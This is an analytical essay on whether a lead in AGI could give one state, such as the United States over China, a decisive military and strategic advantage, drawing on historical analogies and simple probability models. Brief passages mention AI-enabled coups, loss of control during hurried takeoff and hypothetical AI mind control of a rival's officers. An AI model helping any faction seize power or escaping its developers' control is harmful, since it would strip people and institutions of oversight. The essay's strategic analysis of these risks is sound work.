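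For a time, the United States probably had an advantage over other countries. It knew that some encryption in current use was weak, and two of its companies knew how to exploit at least part of that weakness. An intelligence agency with such knowledge might read messages that a foreign government believed were safe, though nothing in the statement suggests that the US government used the findings this way. The advantage is temporary, as the American nuclear monopoly was. It ends for each target when that target changes its encryption, but the agency could still read old messages it had stored.

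The government chose to warn the public, and on December 2 three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) contrasts the three bodies' assurance that there was no immediate and widespread threat with a separate NSA notice the same day, which called the discoveries "a significant threat". *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes a week of conflicting warnings that unsettled markets, after which officials and the companies coordinated their response.

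The warning gave up part of the advantage, because every foreign government learned from it to change its encryption, and foreign researchers learned that there was something to find and that AI could find it. But American banks, companies and agencies use the same encryption as everyone else, so silence would have left them exposed to the next country to make the discovery.

The response was quick because the remedy already existed. Cryptographers had spent years developing the post-quantum standards to protect against a different danger, attacks by quantum computers. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to complete their own switch several years from now but have moved the deadline to the first half of 2027, with critical systems due earlier. How quickly people adapt therefore depends partly on how frightened they are. This supports the skeptics' expectation that threatened parties will respond,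 although defenders will not always have a remedy ready.

Even this response may be too slow if the lead is short. If the companies made their discoveries in September 2026 and a Chinese laboratory needs seven months longer, it would succeed in April 2027, when the two companies might still be finishing their switch. An organization that kept to its old timetable of several years would be exposed to both countries for most of that time. These dates are guesses because the companies have withheld the real ones.

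China may already have found the weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI warn that "American labs are not the only research labs", which is a good reason to hurry but not evidence about any particular Chinese company. A Chinese lab that had found the weaknesses would have the same reasons to tell its government first and keep its methods secret, and its government might see no reason to warn anyone. China's silence therefore doesn't show whether it has found them, and the episode can't be used to estimate how far behind China is.

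The encryption case is also weak evidence about nuclear weapons. Fearon's paper tables of random codes do not depend on the kind of mathematics that the AI systems attacked. The United States had a strong reason to warn the world about the encryption flaw, because it used the same encryption itself. It would not have that reason to reveal a flaw found only in a rival's nuclear command network.

### Whether months are enough

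Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think proponents overrate the advantage of being the first country to reach a given level of AI. Proponents seem to assume that some level gives a state a decisive advantage over any rival even one level below. It is at least as plausible that a state needs a much larger gap, such as level 30 against a rival's level 15, to use illustrative numbers. If each level took two months, a seven-month lead would amount to three or four levels. For the same lead to amount to 15 levels, AI would have to advance one level every two weeks.

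They add that such a lead is hard to build. Following is usually easier than leading, particularly if each gain takes more computing power and data than the last. A follower can also distill the leader's models, steal from the leader or sabotage it. They admit that these arguments are not conclusive, because companies may improve their security and better algorithms could get around the diminishing returns. They conclude only that a decisive advantage is less likely than proponents suggest, and they "modestly" lower their estimate of the benefits of racing.

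Aschenbrenner replies that AI might indeed pass new levels every two weeks. In a fast intelligence explosion, he writes, a few months could separate roughly human-level AI from substantially superhuman AI. At Anthropic's estimated 1.7-fold speedup, a seven-month lead equals about a year of research at the old pace, and at a tenfold speedup it would equal almost six years. On these figures, the present American lead is too small to be decisive, but faster research might make it decisive even if it stayed the same length.

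Much therefore depends on whether followers can also catch up faster. Hiring a rival's researcher, reading its papers or waiting for an open-weight release takes about as long during an intelligence explosion as before it. Distillation gets harder if the leader stops releasing models. But a stolen copy of the leader's weights contains all its progress up to that day, however quickly it made that progress. A follower with AI that can do research can also make discoveries faster on its own, though it starts later and has fewer chips. So a lead of months is most likely to become decisive if the leader can protect its weights. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, no company could protect them against a well-equipped state in 2025.

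They also object to relying on an explosion because a decisive advantage requires some group of people to remain in control of the AI, and they expect rapid, hurried progress to make loss of control more likely. This risk lowers the chance that the leading government could use a large gap between its AI and a rival's, though not the chance that such a gap opens. A government that slowed down to keep control would give its rival time to catch up.

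## Whether the history of military technology applies to general intelligence

Armed forces have often needed decades to make use of new technology, and skeptics usually expect the same with AGI. Such a delay would make even a long lead in AI worth little. Proponents, by contrast, cite wars that a technical lead decided quickly. These comparisons help only if AGI shares whatever caused the historical result, and scholars still disagree about that cause in several of the best-known cases.

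### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (2025) credits the bomb with giving the country unparalleled international influence. But American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy* describes a series of crises during those years, which began in February 1947 and peaked in June 1948, when the Soviet Union blockaded the land routes to West Berlin. Skeptics can fairly ask why AGI would bring world dominance when a monopoly on the most destructive weapon yet built did not.

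One answer is that the United States had very few atomic bombs. NRDC's *Table of US Nuclear Warheads* lists 6 for 1945, 11 for 1946, 32 for 1947, 110 for 1948 and 235 for 1949. The United States would also have had trouble delivering them. In 1947 the Strategic Air Command had only 22 bombers that could carry an atomic bomb, according to *Atomic Cowboys* (Battle 2026), and their crews would have had to fly one-way missions to reach some targets. Target folders were out of date, and the United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949.

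The civilian Atomic Energy Commission held the bombs, and Wellerstein (2025) describes how the armed forces kept pressing to take them over. The commission told military planners so little that their 1947 war plan, Broiler, assumed at least 100 bombs, although there were still barely 50 by June 1948.

American leaders did not always know how weak their position was. In September 1945 Secretary of State James Byrnes reportedly told the Soviet foreign minister that he would pull an atomic bomb "out of my hip pocket" if the stalling continued. Truman learned the true size of the stockpile only in 1947. One person present recalled that he "looked grim and gray", according to American Diplomacy's *The Sandia Pioneers* (2002). It is therefore hard to tell how much of American restraint in these years was due to weakness.

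In *Evaluation of Effect on Soviet War Effort*, a committee of senior officers (Harmon, Rice and colleagues, May 1949) estimated what a full atomic attack would do to the Soviet Union. They assumed that every bomb in the plan would reach its target, in 70 urban areas over about 30 days. They expected up to 2.7 million deaths (about a tenth of Soviet losses in the Second World War) and the loss of 30 to 40 percent of Soviet industrial capacity. They did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender. They thought most of its people would become more willing to fight and its army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe, though fuel shortages would weaken it later.

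Proponents can reply that the United States never had a usable nuclear monopoly because it was short of bombs, aircraft and information, shortages they expect AGI to relieve. Time also mattered, because the American stockpile was doubling about every nine months. In July 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet bomb. If the CIA had been right, the United States would have had more than 1,000 warheads before its rival had one. We can only guess whether it would then have dictated terms to Moscow, but the four years the monopoly actually lasted are weak evidence that it could not have.

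The years after the nuclear monopoly support the skeptics better. By 1955 the United States had about 3,000 warheads and the Soviet Union perhaps 200, yet Washington did not force the Soviet army out of Eastern Europe. Norris (2013), in *The History of the U.S. Nuclear Stockpile 1945-2013*, adds that the Soviet Union eventually matched every later American advance, from the hydrogen bomb to more accurate missiles, so the United States could never sustain or exploit its superiority. But matching an advance usually took some years, so this record will not reassure proponents who expect AI to complete decades of research in that time.

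### The Gulf War

Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to argue that a technical lead needn't be enormous to be overwhelming. By his figures, the American-led coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's lead at 20 or 30 years and attributes the result to technologies such as guided bombs, early stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and through dust.

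Twenty-five years is a long lead by the standards of AI. If China stayed seven months behind, military research would have to run about 43 times faster than its old pace to make 25 years of progress in that time. At the 1.7-fold speedup estimated for Anthropic, the rival would have to be almost 15 years behind. The coalition's forces in 1991 already had their weapons and knew how to use them, so a state seeking the same lead would also need time to build weapons and train its forces.

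The political scientist Stephen Biddle gave a different explanation in *Victory Misunderstood* (1996). The coalition lost fewer than one soldier in 3,000, less than a tenth of Israel's loss rate in the Six-Day War of 1967. Biddle argues that better equipment alone cannot account for this, because Marines who attacked in older tanks also suffered very few losses. The Iraqis made serious mistakes. They piled loose sand in front of their vehicles, which marked their positions without stopping a tank shell, and they often failed to post observers who could warn of an attack. Biddle also drew on computer simulations of one tank battle, 73 Easting, in which American losses rose sharply if the Iraqis avoided such mistakes, and also if the Americans lacked their best technology.

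On this account, technology and skill each increased the effect of the other. Against advanced weapons, an army suffered for errors it might have survived in an earlier era, and the same weapons would have been much less effective against a competent enemy. Weisiger draws a similar lesson from the Iraq War of 2003. He expects militaries that use AI well to increase their lead over those unprepared for modern battle, but to gain less against an advanced opponent.

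AGI may provide skill as well as technology, so Biddle's explanation supports skeptics less than it first appears to. An AI that could watch every exercise, correct every officer and rehearse each plan many times might supply both the technology and the skill that Biddle thinks the coalition needed. Ordinary AI could also help the weaker side. Armies have long known how to dig proper fighting positions, but the Iraqi army did not apply that knowledge. A defender whose AI only caught such mistakes would be harder to rout than Iraq was, even against a state with more capable AI.

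### Conquests by small forces

Proponents cite European conquests because a few hundred people sometimes brought down an empire. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca ruler Atahualpa with 168 men. Daniel Kokotajlo, later the lead author of *AI 2027*, argued from such cases in a 2020 essay that a modest advantage in technology, combined with cunning and experience, can be enough to take over a much larger society.

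Steel and horses helped the Spanish conquer the Aztec and Inca empires, but disease and division had already weakened both. Cortés besieged the Aztec capital with tens of thousands of indigenous allies who hated Aztec rule, after smallpox had killed a large part of the city's population. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had only just won a civil war. Neither empire could retaliate against Spain.

Where those conditions were missing, Europeans did much worse. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), the political scientist J. C. Sharman argues that before the nineteenth century Europeans had no decisive military advantage over the major powers of Asia and Africa, and relied mostly on deferring to those powers and on local alliances. Even later, the gap could close quickly when the weaker side could buy the same weapons. At Adwa in 1896, an Ethiopian army with imported rifles and cannon destroyed an Italian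 one. At Omdurman two years later, by contrast, a British-led army with machine guns and modern artillery killed more than 10,000 Sudanese and lost fewer than 50 men.

A nuclear power today resembles Ethiopia more than the Aztec empire, since it already has the weapon that makes invasion so dangerous. The politics of the conquest of Mexico may still be relevant. Cortés won largely by finding out who hated whom and leading a coalition, and an AI that understood a rival's factions better than that rival's government did might do something similar. That would support the strategy of gradual pressure and persuasion more than it supports a sudden military victory. Unlike the Aztecs, modern governments have an earlier example to learn from, and they have spies, allies and AI advisers of their own.

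### Electricity, aircraft carriers and slow adoption

In *Engines of Power* (2023), Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that AI is better compared with electricity than with a weapon. Electricity is a general-purpose technology, meaning one that can improve almost every part of an economy. They find that such technologies change military power broadly but late, and that much of the effect is indirect, because a more productive economy can equip a better army. The states that benefit most are those whose industries have adopted the technology widely, and these may not include the state that invented it.

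Factories were slow to adopt electric power. Thomas Edison opened his first commercial power station in New York in 1882, but in 1899 electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and their share did not reach half until about 1919. The economic historian Paul David explained why in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). A steam-powered factory drove all its machines from one long rotating shaft, and replacing the steam engine with a single large electric motor saved little. Big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the flow of work, which often meant waiting until the old building wore out.

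In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Erin Dumbacher (2025) of the Council on Foreign Relations likewise calls AGI an information technology, like electricity or the first digital computers, and argues that it has no military effect until someone connects it to hardware such as a fighter jet or a pipeline. Her example of software with a physical effect is Stuxnet, a cyberattack that slowed Iran's uranium centrifuges. AGI could still produce a strategic surprise, but she expects rivals to respond, as armies in Ukraine have responded to radio jamming by steering drones through fiber-optic cable.

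Dumbacher's point about hardware is sound, but it does not show that the delay would be long, because much of the hardware already exists and runs on software. Stuxnet, for example, needed only access to the centrifuges Iran already had. The comparison with electricity fits AGI better where users must replace buildings and machines than where a new program can run on old equipment.

Armed forces also have their own reasons to adopt innovations slowly. Michael Horowitz, one of the editors of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that an innovation spreads readily when it is cheap and fits how an organization already works. When it is expensive, only rich states adopt it. When it requires an organization to change its structure and its idea of its purpose, old and successful organizations often fail to adopt it even if they can easily afford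 it.

Aircraft carriers required both money and reorganization. Britain built the first one with a full-length flight deck, *Argus*, in 1918. But it had just put its naval aircraft under the new Royal Air Force, whose leaders cared more about bombers, and the navy did not get them back until 1939. By then the United States and Japan, which had left naval aviation with their navies, had overtaken Britain, even though it had the technology and the shipyards.

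### If the invention can do the organizing

Proponents raise a serious objection to these comparisons. People had to work out how to use past inventions, which meant redesigning factories around the electric motor and arguing with the Royal Air Force over the carrier, whereas AGI by definition could do that kind of work itself. Mitre opened his Senate testimony by asking what the government would do if a company announced a model equal to a million programmers, each as good as the top 1 percent of human ones. Such a model would be more like a workforce than a machine. If part of that workforce wrote doctrine, trained crews and planned supply, the lags that Ding, Dafoe and Horowitz describe might shrink, as might the time needed for research.

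The nuclear monopoly is a good test because it is fairly clear what held the United States back. An AGI in 1946 might have solved the technical trouble that threatened to close the Hanford reactor, the source of the bombs' plutonium. It might also have worked out better doctrine than a board of air force officers, which, as Battle recounts, concluded that atomic bombs were simply additional bombs. It could have organized the target folders, but it could not have corrected them without new photographs or spies.

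Other obstacles had little to do with intelligence. In July 1948 the armed services asked for a combined budget of $29 billion, about twice what Truman would allow. He feared that rearmament might provoke the Soviets, and the services fought each other over the money. The planners relied on a wrong count of the atomic bombs because the government kept the correct count secret from them. Truman had deliberately given custody of the bombs to a civilian commission. A more intelligent adviser could have pointed out the drawbacks of these choices but would have needed authority to reverse them.

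Disputes over money and control account for more of the delay as AI speeds up the other work. Suppose a new weapon takes ten years to field, with four years of design and planning, four of testing and construction, and two of disputes. If AGI does the design and planning ten times faster, the total falls to 6.4 years. If robots then make testing and construction four times faster, it falls to 3.4 years, two of which are disputes. To cut the total much further, the government would have to end the disputes by letting a person or the AGI decide.

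How long a state takes to adopt a military technology depends partly on how urgent its government thinks the matter is, and frightened governments have moved quickly before. The Manhattan Project went from a new army office to a bomb in about three years because the United States gave one general extraordinary authority and almost unlimited money. A state that believed it was racing for world dominance would tolerate much less delay than Britain did over its carriers.

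Giving authority to an AGI is a larger step than giving it to a general. A note in the volume by Kreps and colleagues cites research on AI-enabled coups, in which the head of an AI project, a military official or a head of state builds an AI workforce loyal to one person. Human institutions slow things down, but they make it hard to seize power because thousands of people would have to go along. Officers, legislators and rival ministers therefore have good reason to resist a system that could run the armed forces without them. A ruler might also resist, fearing whoever controls the system.

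Jon Lindsay, who studies military technology at Georgia Tech, doubts that anyone could hand these decisions over to machines even if they wanted to. In *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology* (2025), he divides military decision-making into the usual cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. He argues that machines can observe, predict and carry out attacks, but that judgment guides the whole cycle and depends on goals, values and commitments that computers do not have. He puts the chance of AGI by 2027, 2030 or even 2041 at approximately zero.

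That forecast looks much too confident given the progress of 2026. The argument about values is stronger, because a state does have to decide what it wants. But it needs to decide that far less often than it needs to choose a target, a supplier or a training schedule. Leaders who set the aims and left the rest to AGI would keep judgment in human hands, in Lindsay's sense, and still remove most of the delay. His argument does hold for the largest decisions, such as whether winning is worth the risk of losing a city, because nobody can settle those by intelligence alone.

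### How far superior intelligence can go against an opponent

Weisiger's argument that even a perfect intelligence has to gamble against an unpredictable enemy does not depend on institutions being slow. His main example is the German conquest of France in 1940. Germany deceived the Allies about where its main attack would fall, and sent its armor through the Ardennes forest while the best French and British units moved into the Low Countries. If Allied generals had understood the plan sooner and turned back, they could have encircled the attackers. Weisiger writes that an AGI might have identified the German plan as the best gamble available, but the plan would still have been a gamble.

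A small game makes the argument exact. Suppose an attacker can take a northern or a southern route, and the defender can guard only one. An attack succeeds 90 percent of the time on the unguarded route and 30 percent of the time on the guarded one. An AGI that can predict the defender's choice succeeds 90 percent of the time. If the defender tosses a coin in private, the attacker succeeds

½ × 90% + ½ × 30% = 60%

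of the time, however intelligent it is.

This limit is real, and it applies equally if AGI runs the whole army. But flipping a coin protects the defender only against prediction. If AGI also designs weapons that raise the attacker's chance of success on the guarded route from 30 to 80 percent, the attacker succeeds 85 percent of the time overall, even if the defender still flips the coin.

Small advantages also add up. If battles are independent and equally important, an army with a 60 percent chance of winning each one has about an 85 percent chance of winning most of 25 battles and about a 98 percent chance of winning most of 101. Poker shows the same effect. In 2017 a program called Libratus played 120,000 hands against four leading professionals. It could not see their cards and lost many hands, but it won the match decisively. Weisiger is right that a superior intelligence would lose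 a significant portion of the time, but it could still win nearly every long war it fought.

The calculation reverses when a single failure would be disastrous for the attacker. Germany's gamble in France succeeded, but its next major one, against the Soviet Union a year later, failed. Weisiger's argument is therefore weakest for a long conventional war, where a state can absorb defeats, and strongest for a disarming nuclear strike, which no state can repeat. It also applies to a state that wants to subdue all its rivals one after another.

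The fall of France in 1940 can also support the proponents, as an example of superior planning defeating a peer without a significant technical lead. Germany did not have more tanks than the Allies, or generally better ones, but it defeated a great power in six weeks, mainly through better ideas about how to use them. Weisiger would point out that the French were poorly prepared for such an attack. He argues that on today's battlefield, troops who disperse, take cover and give up ground to gain time leave no easy route for an AGI to find, because "all the intelligence in the world cannot reason around a well-prepared defense".

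He also expects early military AGI to have blind spots, as current AI does, which a motivated enemy would look for. The enemy would probably find some of them in a war of several years, but it might find none in an attack that was over within hours, because it would have few chances to look.

Weisiger argues that counter-innovation can offset the advantage of speed. Both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and simple nets. This argument also holds if AGI runs the attacker's institutions, because it depends on what the defender does. But the two sides in Ukraine adapt at human speed. If only the attacker could redesign its drones overnight, the defender's nets and jammers would have to work against each new design, and the defender might spend much of the war one version behind.

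### Limits from physics, information and computation

Fearon's list of limits on AGI, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, starts with the laws of physics, which rule out faster-than-light travel, and with randomization. He then argues that an AGI would lack the information to predict whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because the answer depends on too many interactions that nobody can observe. He compares this to predicting next week's winning lottery number, or whether it will rain in Beijing on a given day far ahead.

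More intelligence improves prediction less than one might hope when small errors grow quickly, as they do in weather forecasting. If errors in a forecast double every two days, measuring today's weather a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply an error by about a thousand. Another thousandfold improvement adds another 20 days. Small differences probably also grow quickly in wars and crises, so the same limit would apply to predicting them.

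However, a leader planning a campaign does not need a forecast of the whole future and may only need to know where an enemy brigade will be tomorrow. Fearon's stronger point is that even if AGI made better estimates of the probability of events such as a nuclear strike, people would have trouble telling, because there is no record of similar cases to check the estimates against. This limit would remain even if AGI replaced every planner, as long as people still had to decide whether to believe it.

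Fearon's last kind of limit concerns groups. Besides Arrow's theorem, he cites the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem, which shows roughly that no general method of collective choice can guarantee that everyone will state their preferences truthfully. Of all his limits, this one would weaken the most if AGI replaced institutions. Much of the friction he describes arises because people in different departments want different things and hide what they know. A million copies of one AI might share a goal and pass on everything they learned. They would still have to deal with human suppliers, allies and voters, and their owners would have to be sure that the copies shared the goal. But an organization made up mostly of such copies would avoid much of what has slowed armed forces.

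*What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), a RAND working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, considers what physics and computational complexity rule out. If adding one more item to a problem doubles the work, a computer a million times faster can handle only about 20 more items. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that even exponential improvement cannot keep up with problems whose difficulty grows faster still. He concedes that AI often gets around such limits with shortcuts, but adds that for some problems no shortcut gives even an approximately good answer.

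*10 quick takes about AGI* goes further and denies that the theorems have any practical bearing on what AI can do. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Gwern objects that even a small advantage in intelligence can be very valuable. In war, a state can beat its rival without finding the perfect plan. The limits apply to both sides, but a side that could plan with 20 more moving parts than the other might still win, even though it would be no closer to solving the general problem. Complexity protects the weaker side mainly when that side can choose the problem, as it can when it hides missile launchers.

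Some tasks also have a ceiling, beyond which more intelligence doesn't improve performance. *The Singularity May Be Near* (Yampolskiy, 2017) gives the example of checkers, which a computer has solved. Two perfect players always draw. If some part of war resembled checkers, a defender who played it well enough could hold out against an opponent of any intelligence, and Fearon and Weisiger in effect believe that hiding a few nuclear weapons is such a part. But war has no fixed rules or set of weapons, and a side that is losing can try to invent new weapons.

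Even an agent at the theoretical limit of intelligence could be unlucky. Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues (2026) of Google DeepMind describe a continuum of machine intelligence whose endpoint, Universal AI, is well understood in theory. One of them, Marcus Hutter, defined such an agent mathematically some 20 years ago. It considers every computable explanation of what it has observed, gives more weight to simpler ones, and takes the action with the best expected result. No real computer could run it, and it would still have to choose under uncertainty. Dafoe also made the comparison between AI and electricity, so someone can take superintelligence seriously and still expect AI to spread through armed forces in a familiar way.

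### Arguing about powers that nobody has seen

Proponents can meet each of these limits by supposing a further invention. Fearon objects to this habit as "Calvinball" and illustrates it with an imaginary exchange. Someone supposes that AGI will build a perfect missile shield, and he answers that a state could smuggle bombs in along drug-trafficking routes. He replies "That would really be something" when someone then supposes that AGI will detect all smuggling.

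Fearon concludes that if AGI could have unlimited powers, the only rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere at once, by force if necessary. Racing to get it first would make little sense, because no system of accountability would be strong enough for people to trust even their own government with such powers. This conclusion is awkward for Aschenbrenner, who wants the United States to win the race. Katzke and Futerman share Fearon's conclusion about racing but reach it from the opposite premise.

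The objection should not rule out every weapon that does not yet exist. In March 1940 the physicists Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls sent the British government a memorandum about a bomb that nobody had built. They named the material, uranium-235, explained how to separate it, and calculated that 5 kilograms might explode with the force of several thousand tons of dynamite. Their estimate of the smallest amount that would explode was far too low, but other physicists could check the reasoning, and officials could ask what a factory would cost and how long it would take to build.

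Some of the proponents' claims already meet that standard. An AI that finds launchers in existing satellite images would use a known mechanism on data of known quality, so both sides can argue about how well it would work. They can argue about cheap interceptors and self-replicating factories in the same way. The claim that an AI could control the minds of a rival's officers does not meet the standard yet, because nobody has described how such control would work or what would stop it. It may still be possible. When Rutherford dismissed atomic power in 1933, nobody could have written the Frisch-Peierls memorandum, because uranium fission was not discovered until five years later.

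## Which observations should change each side's mind

Even when both sides can check a claim, the result settles little unless they know how much the whole argument depends on that claim. A test of submarine tracking matters a great deal to someone whose only doubt is about nuclear forces, but very little to someone who expects AI progress to stall.

### How the disagreements combine

One way to see this is to give each link a probability, assuming the earlier links hold, and multiply the probabilities. The numbers below are invented for an imaginary proponent and two imaginary skeptics, each of whom disagrees with the proponent about only one link.

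| Link, if the earlier ones hold | Proponent | Nuclear skeptic | Takeoff skeptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research speeds up sharply | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Designs become fielded systems | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| The leader neutralizes or bypasses nuclear retaliation | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.6 |
| The lead lasts long enough | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Leaders can and will use the advantage | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **All five** | **19%** | **1.6%** | **7%** |

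Two people can both think a decisive advantage unlikely but need different evidence to change their minds. If research clearly sped up, the takeoff skeptic and the proponent would agree on a probability of 24 percent, but the nuclear skeptic's estimate would rise only from 1.6 to 2 percent. Even if the nuclear skeptic were certain of the other four links, that estimate would reach only 5 percent.

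In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney estimates a roughly 25 percent chance that Chinese threats or attacks would delay an American superintelligence project by at least six months. Delaney gets this figure by multiplying the chance that China would expect the project to disempower it (70 percent), the chance that China would then act (60 percent), and the chance that the United States would back down (60 percent).

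Delaney treats these premises as largely independent, but also notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The five links depend on one another in a similar way. Suppose there is an even chance that AI turns out to be extremely capable, in which case each link has a 0.9 chance of holding. Otherwise each has a 0.5 chance. On average, each link has a 0.7 chance, and multiplying five of those gives 17 percent. But the true figure is

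½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 31%.

Evidence about one link should also change the estimates for the others. In this example, learning that research had sped up would raise the probability of each remaining link from 0.70 to about 0.76. A nuclear skeptic who saw AI do decades of research in a year should therefore raise their estimate for the nuclear link at least slightly above 0.05.

The conditions for a decisive advantage can also work against each other. A very fast takeoff might frighten a rival into attacking before the leading state could use its advantage, or cause hurried developers to lose control of their AI.

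Multiplying the probabilities of the links also leaves out routes that skip a link. Persuading a rival's elite to give in, for example, would not require robot factories or an attack on the rival's missiles. If that route has an independent 5 percent chance of working, and the table covers only military routes, the nuclear skeptic's total would roughly quadruple, from 1.6 to about 6.5 percent, while the proponent's would rise only from 19 to 23 percent. People who are confident that nuclear forces will survive therefore have the most reason to study routes that bypass them.

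### How much an observation should count

An observation is evidence only to the extent that one side expected it more than the other did. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, makes this exact. It uses odds, meaning the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the observation if the claim is true ÷ chance of it if the claim is false).

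The nuclear skeptic's 5 percent corresponds to odds of 1 to 19. Suppose a navy reports a tracking result that is three times as likely if the nuclear link holds as if it does not. That report should move the skeptic to odds of 3 to 19, or about 14 percent, and the proponent from 60 to 82 percent. Two more reports of equal strength would bring the skeptic to 59 percent, roughly where the proponent started, provided the reports were independent. Three exercises by the same navy with the same sonar would together count for little more than one exercise.

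The lack of a result can also be evidence. Suppose the tracking result has a 60 percent chance of appearing by 2032 if the nuclear link holds and a 20 percent chance if it does not. If it hasn't appeared by then, a proponent who was 60 percent confident in the link should drop to 43 percent. Proponents can avoid this correction if they don't name a date by which they expect the result.

The table lists observations that would bear on each crux, with a rough judgment of how strong each would be as evidence. "Weak" evidence is less than twice as likely on one view as on the other, "moderate" evidence is two to five times as likely, and "strong" evidence is more than five times as likely.

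| Crux | Observation | Favors | Strength | Who could see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research speed | AI halves the length of several complete weapons programs, including physical trials | Proponents | Strong | Defense ministries and contractors |
| Research speed | AI speeds up software work, but weapons programs take as long as before | Skeptics | Moderate | Defense ministries, contractors, public auditors |
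| Fielding | Robot output doubles every year from a base of millions, with fewer and fewer workers per robot | Proponents | Moderate | Almost anyone, from trade data and satellite images |
| Nuclear forces | A navy continuously tracks missile submarines in exercises, though their crews may use any decoy or route | Proponents | Strong | That navy, and perhaps foreign spies |
| Nuclear forces | Cheap interceptors stop missiles carrying decoys that the defenders have never seen | Proponents | Moderate | The testing agency and, in part, rivals watching the tests |
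| The lead | The US-China gap widens in both months and capability during a period of fast progress | Proponents | Moderate | Evaluators with access to unreleased models |
| The lead | A follower copies or matches the leader's best unreleased model within weeks | Skeptics | Moderate | The two developers and their governments |
| Adaptation | A nuclear state rebuilds or moves its forces within months, and its rival loses track of them | Skeptics | Strong | The rival; outsiders see only the rebuilding |
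| Use | A nuclear power gives way on a vital matter without a war | Proponents | Strong | Everyone, but probably too late |

Each of these observations could have a cause other than AI. Weapons programs might get shorter because a frightened government cut its paperwork, as governments did in the Second World War. A better test is to compare the time from the first prototype to the end of trials in programs that use AI heavily and in similar programs that do not. METR's estimate that AI has sped up Anthropic's progress 1.7-fold is not evidence about weapons development times, because it concerns software.

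Humanoid robot output has lately been doubling about every six months, but it was only about 16,000 in 2025. If it doubled once a year instead, it would take six years to reach a million. An ordinary investment boom could also produce fast growth, so a steady fall in the number of workers needed to build each robot would be better evidence that robots were starting to build robots.

A navy that hunts its own submarines in an exercise has an easier task than it would in war, because it knows how they sound and when they left port. Failing to find them would therefore be stronger evidence than finding them. So far the evidence favors the skeptics, because the latest survey of detection methods found only incremental improvement, which came from applying AI to passive sonar.

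To suggest that the leader is pulling away, the US-China gap must widen in months as well as in capability, because faster progress would widen the capability gap even if the lag stayed the same. If the lag, now estimated at four to nine months, grew to 18 while AI was improving faster than ever, the leader's advances would probably be speeding up its further research in a way that followers could not copy.

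If a threatened state rebuilds its nuclear forces, that alone is weak evidence for either side, because both expect it to react. Satellite images from 2021 showed China building hundreds of new missile silos, which showed that a nuclear state can expand quickly, but China had reasons to do so without AGI. The two sides disagree about whether the reaction would work in time, and only the state tracking those forces could tell whether it had lost them.

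### Evidence that hardly separates the sides

Benchmark records attract the most attention but do little to settle this dispute. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* come from two groups that agreed, in a joint essay in Asterisk, that AI would soon match or beat experts on most existing tests. They thought a single system might do so by 2027 or 2028 on every capability test cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. A record that both groups expect should hardly change anyone's mind about which group is right.

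Narayanan and Kapoor disagree with *AI 2027* about what record test scores mean. They think the tests measure real work poorly, and they expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years. *AI 2027* treats some tests, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close AI is to automating AI research. A record on RE-Bench could therefore shift someone's view of takeoff a little, but it would provide almost no evidence about submarines.

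Participants in an AGI discussion reported by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also thought that benchmark-based definitions were poorly suited to judging strategic risk. They preferred to ask whether a system could automate much of research and development, work alone for long periods, or affect military outcomes.

Other popular evidence is also weak because both sides already expect it. Proponents and skeptics both expect AI-guided drones to defeat poorly prepared armies, so another such victory would be weak evidence about whether AI could defeat a nuclear power. Both also expect AI to find serious software flaws and company executives to predict that superintelligence is near, whether or not it is.

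### What would change particular authors' minds

Few authors have set out in advance what would change their minds. Narayanan and Kapoor come closest, accepting that their view will have failed, or stopped being useful, if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade. Their framework could still hold if strong AGI arrives more gradually. Both groups that wrote the joint essay are working on measurements that could distinguish their two futures before either arrives.

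Among the skeptics, Lalwani has conceded that a fast takeoff could change the calculation. Fast progress in laboratories would not be enough to persuade Winter-Levy, however. He told 80,000 Hours that he expects testing, military doctrine and political approval to lag behind that progress by an unknowable amount. Evidence that a large armed force had reorganized itself around a new AI system within months would address his objection more directly than a better model would.

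In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon grants that the time a defender has to adjust could matter in conventional war. He says he does not know whether one side could ever disable its enemy's military networks while keeping its own free of flaws, or whether the enemy would notice beforehand. A demonstration that one side could do this would probably change his mind about conventional war but not about nuclear weapons, where he makes an exception only for mind control.

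Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who wrote the volume's chapter on arms control, expect no substantial gap between when major powers reach the same AI milestone. They also think uncertainty about the size of a lead would discourage bold moves. Neither assumption would hold if a rival took two years to match an important American system and American officials knew in advance that it would.

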